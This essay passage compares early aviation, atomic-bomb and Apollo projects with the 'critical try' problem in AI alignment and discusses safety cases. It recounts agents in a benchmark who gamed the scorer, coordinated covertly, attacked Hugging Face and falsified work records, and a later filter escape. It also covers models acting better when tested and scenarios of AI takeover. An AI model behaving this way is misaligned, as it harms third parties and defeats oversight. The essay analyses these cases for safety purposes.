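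### Aeroplanes, atomic bombs and the Moon

In May 1900, Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that earlier experimenters had spent far too little time in the air to learn to balance, and that he planned to practise in a glider tethered like a kite. His plan was a research strategy rather than a design for a powered aeroplane. He had identified a central difficulty and an inexpensive way to work on it.

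The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had expected from published figures, so they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes. They made hundreds of flights in an improved glider in 1902 and only then built a machine with an engine. On 14 December 1903 it stalled just after take-off and hit the sand. They repaired it and flew three days later. A crash could have killed the pilot, but a failed flight did not have to end the project.

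The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had much more money and science but no reliable plan at the start. In October 1942 its director, General Leslie Groves, asked scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of nuclear material a bomb would need (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). They told him they were probably right within a factor of ten, so if they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer told to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

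He responded by pursuing several methods at once, to save time and avoid relying on only one. For the bomb itself, Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, preferred a gun that would fire one piece of nuclear material into another. According to *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System*, a technical history, the original plan was to use this design with either uranium or plutonium. A smaller group worked on implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the material together from all sides. The US Department of Energy notes that implosion had a low priority because the gun seemed so simple and practical.

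In the spring of 1944, the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in an earlier sample, so in a gun-type bomb the reaction would start before the two pieces of plutonium met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July, the project had to give up the plutonium gun. As Lenfle describes it, the project had no bomb design for its plutonium and no usable supply of material for the design it did have. Within two weeks, the laboratory reorganised to concentrate on implosion.

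Even then, nobody had a finished design. Chadwick (2021), in *Who invented the first plutonium pit?*, writes that the original plutonium core wasn't working as intended, and that the physicist Robert Christy proposed its replacement in late 1944. The laboratory probably fixed the overall design on 28 February 1945. It tested the bomb less than five months later, in the Trinity explosion.

When President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, NASA had not yet decided how Apollo would do it. In July 1962 it chose to use a small lander that would separate from the main spacecraft in orbit around the Moon and rejoin it afterwards, and it designed the lander in detail later. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft's cabin. Crews then practised the mission in stages.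 In May 1969, Apollo 10 took a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface, and Apollo 11 landed two months later.

| Project | What existed at the start | When the builders had a detailed design | Experience before the decisive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright aeroplane | A strategy for learning to control a glider (1900) | 1903 | Wind-tunnel tests, hundreds of glides and a failed take-off |
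| Uranium bomb | Several possible designs (1942) | By 1945 | Measurements and tests of parts, but no full test |
| Plutonium bomb | Several possible designs (1942) | February 1945 | Experiments with explosives, then a full test |
| Apollo | A goal (1961), then a flight mode (1962) | Later in the 1960s | Ground tests and practice missions in space |

None of these projects had a blueprint at the start, let alone decades earlier. By the time of the decisive use, the builders of the bombs and the Moon lander had detailed designs and good reasons to expect them to work. This history is therefore evidence against requiring a blueprint from the beginning, but it gives some support to requiring one by the time of the critical try.

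### Trusting an untested design

The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima is the most useful case, because its builders went ahead without a full test (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The plutonium bomb had unknowns that the scientists could settle only by testing it. They feared that its explosives would go off unevenly and produce a dud. Lenfle reports that Groves reluctantly approved the test despite its cost, because so much about the design remained uncertain.

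The same laboratory therefore treated two designs differently within a few weeks. Its scientists had more reason to trust the uranium gun because they already understood artillery and had theory and measurements for the nuclear part. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes how the project measured, with increasing accuracy, how likely neutrons were to interact with nuclei, which physicists needed to calculate how much material would sustain a chain reaction. The engineers could also test the ordinary equipment. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says they had developed two bomb models by March 1944 and began testing them with B-29 aircraft.

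The uranium bomb therefore had something close to a blueprint before its first use, including a theoretical argument that the design would work. Apollo relied on a similar combination, with engineers using Newton's laws to predict where the spacecraft would go and practice missions to learn how the equipment and crews behaved. Carlsmith cites the Moon landing as an example of people getting something complicated right the first time, and says they generally do this by practising where less is at stake.

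The Trinity test also raised a question that nobody could safely settle by experiment. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. If he was right, nobody would survive the first explosion to try again, so the test was a critical try in Yudkowsky's sense. Other physicists calculated that the air would lose energy too quickly for such a reaction to spread. They could trust the answer because they had a good theory of the processes involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system's goals will turn out.

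Even a good theory can lead to a bad calculation. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, produced an explosion of about 15 megatons instead of the predicted six, because the bomb's designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. If even a smaller error could be fatal, people would need to rely on more than one calculation.

They would also need an institution that acts on the answer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* says that at least two people had worked out, in classified reports, how Chernobyl's type of reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The authorities thought the technical fix was too expensive, so they told operators to avoid those conditions, but the control room didn't display a number the operators needed to do that. If this account is accurate, the necessary analysis existed before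 the accident but didn't prevent it.

### Limits of the comparison

The three projects are famous because they succeeded. Samuel Langley's government-funded aeroplane fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903. The Soviet N1 Moon rocket failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972, after engineers had skipped a ground test of the complete first stage. The three successes show that a project can start without a blueprint and still work, but not how often that happens.

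Failure would also have done much less harm. If the Hiroshima bomb had been a dud, the United States would have lost scarce uranium and a military advantage. If Apollo 11 had crashed, its crew might have died, but NASA could have tried again. The people running both projects could reasonably accept risks that nobody should take when everyone's life is at stake.

The most important difference is that none of these machines could deceive the people testing it. The new plutonium was a surprise, but its properties didn't change once the measurements were over, and a wing doesn't produce more lift because it is in a wind tunnel. But an AI system may behave better when it recognises a test, so a long series of successful practice missions could make developers more confident without making the system any safer.

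AI developers have a large advantage over NASA's engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a system, go back to an earlier version and look for signs of trouble inside the network. Being able to experiment this easily makes Christiano's optimism about learning before the critical try more plausible, provided the results hold when the system is no longer being tested.

### What the Hugging Face attack taught

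In July 2026, developers had a large failure to learn from. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was meant to work alone. Some found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

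The trouble usually started when agents that had accidentally been given impossible tasks looked for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack grew out of this search and seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own task in experiments to get information for the group.

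The agents also expected the scorer to check the records of their work, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small-scale. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked some of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. OpenAI didn't pay them but supplied about $400,000 of free access to its models. Even so, the report is much better evidence than a company's account of itself.

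OpenAI's response fits Christiano's view that people can learn from failures before the critical try. OpenAI let the investigators in while its own inquiry was under way, and invited them back twice when they asked for clarification or pointed out gaps in the data. It also published its own report. The August training pause and the September proposal about safety cases both came after the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such inquiries to be routine after serious incidents, with outside experts able to run the models and study their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

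But in September, despite two months of lessons about containment, another OpenAI agent got past a network filter. This failure was far smaller than the July attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Some lessons from July should carry over to stronger systems because they are about the developers' mistakes. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and let supposedly isolated agents share a system they could communicate through, which would be mistakes with any model. Lessons about the agents themselves are less likely to carry over. The investigators could reconstruct the attack because the agents discussed it on a message board and in their written reasoning. A more capable system might hide its plans better, or realise that nobody was checking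 its records and submit a false answer.

There is also evidence that some models behave better when they recognise a test. This doesn't always happen, since the Hugging Face agents knew that a scorer would judge them and still behaved badly. But they also tried to falsify records, which shows that agents can tailor what they present to what they think an examiner will check. If a stronger system did this well, its good results would be poor evidence of what it would do when nobody could stop it.

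So the attack partly supports both sides. It shows that a failure well short of catastrophe can teach developers a lot and change what they do. But it gives much less reason to think they will learn enough, because the failures most like a fatal one may also be the easiest for a capable system to hide.

### Can people avoid a critical try?

A danger can threaten everyone without involving a critical try. A commenter on *Irretrievability* gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If there is time to send a spacecraft to deflect it, see what happens and send another, people have a deadline but more than one try. If their only defence is a shield close to Earth, they face a critical try, because they can't find out whether the shield works until the asteroid arrives.

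Carlsmith thinks people might be able to avoid some critical tries with AI as well. He defines them by the first point at which AI systems could take over if they tried, and separates four cases:

- One system could take over without help from any other AI.
- A group of systems could take over by coordinating.
- Many systems could disempower humanity by seeking power separately within a short period.
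- Many systems could do the same over a longer period.

He thinks people should try to prevent the first case by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system. The second is harder to avoid, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others, and all the systems together might then be able to overpower everyone. One defence would be to stop the systems from coordinating. The July attack suggests this defence could fail, because hundreds of agents organised even though OpenAI meant to isolate them.

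The third case is harder still because it requires no communication. A war or natural disaster might give many systems a good opportunity at about the same time, or one system's attempt might encourage others. If the attempts were spread over a longer period, people would have more chance to notice the first ones and stop them.

If people could keep every group of AI systems too weak to take over, they could keep learning from failures, and the second step of the argument for a blueprint would fail. But Carlsmith expects this to be difficult if AI development continues unabated. He also warns that people may not know when a critical try is happening. Since they can't count on avoiding a critical try, they still need to decide what evidence to require before one.

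### What one chance does require

With only one chance, people need good reason for confidence by the time they operate the critical system. A blueprint finished a month beforehand could provide that as well as one from 1990, so the argument doesn't support demanding a blueprint decades ahead. Some of the research may take decades, which is a reason to have a research strategy that early but doesn't require a finished design.

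The case for having a blueprint immediately before the critical try is much stronger. The scientists at Los Alamos could skip a full test of the uranium bomb because they had a design and a theory that predicted what it would do. A full test before a critical try is impossible by definition, and good behaviour in smaller tests may be misleading. If nothing else could justify enough confidence, people would need a blueprint.

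A safety case might instead rest on a combination of imperfect arguments, as Buhl and colleagues suggest. These could draw on a partial theory of training, evidence from inside the network, experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and restrictions that don't depend on the system's cooperation. Yudkowsky himself writes that mathematics can't prove an AI system safe even in principle. Nobody has yet produced a strong safety case of this kind for a critical system.

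The argument therefore supports requiring a strong safety case before the critical try. A complete blueprint is the best way to make that case, but perhaps not the only way. Like a blueprint, the safety case must give a reason to expect the system to stay aligned when it becomes able to take over. A record of good behaviour in weaker systems isn't enough, because those systems may never have had the opportunity to behave badly.

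A company can't wait until it is sure that the critical try has come before requiring a safety case. Suppose the critical system is equally likely to be any of the next ten models. If the company required a safety case only once the critical system had more likely than not arrived, it would start with the sixth model, and there would be a 50% chance that the critical system was among the five it had already run without one. It should instead require a safety case for every model that might plausibly be critical, even though this takes a lot of work on models that turn out to be harmless.

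How good the odds must be before going ahead is a separate choice. Yudkowsky would accept a considerable risk of disaster because he thinks the present course is almost certain to kill everyone. Someone who believes that waiting is fairly safe should demand much better odds. Having only one chance can't settle this disagreement, because that could be true whether waiting is dangerous or safe.

Groves could test the plutonium bomb to settle his doubts about it, but a company with similar doubts before a critical try can't run such a test. It has to resolve them some other way or leave the system switched off.
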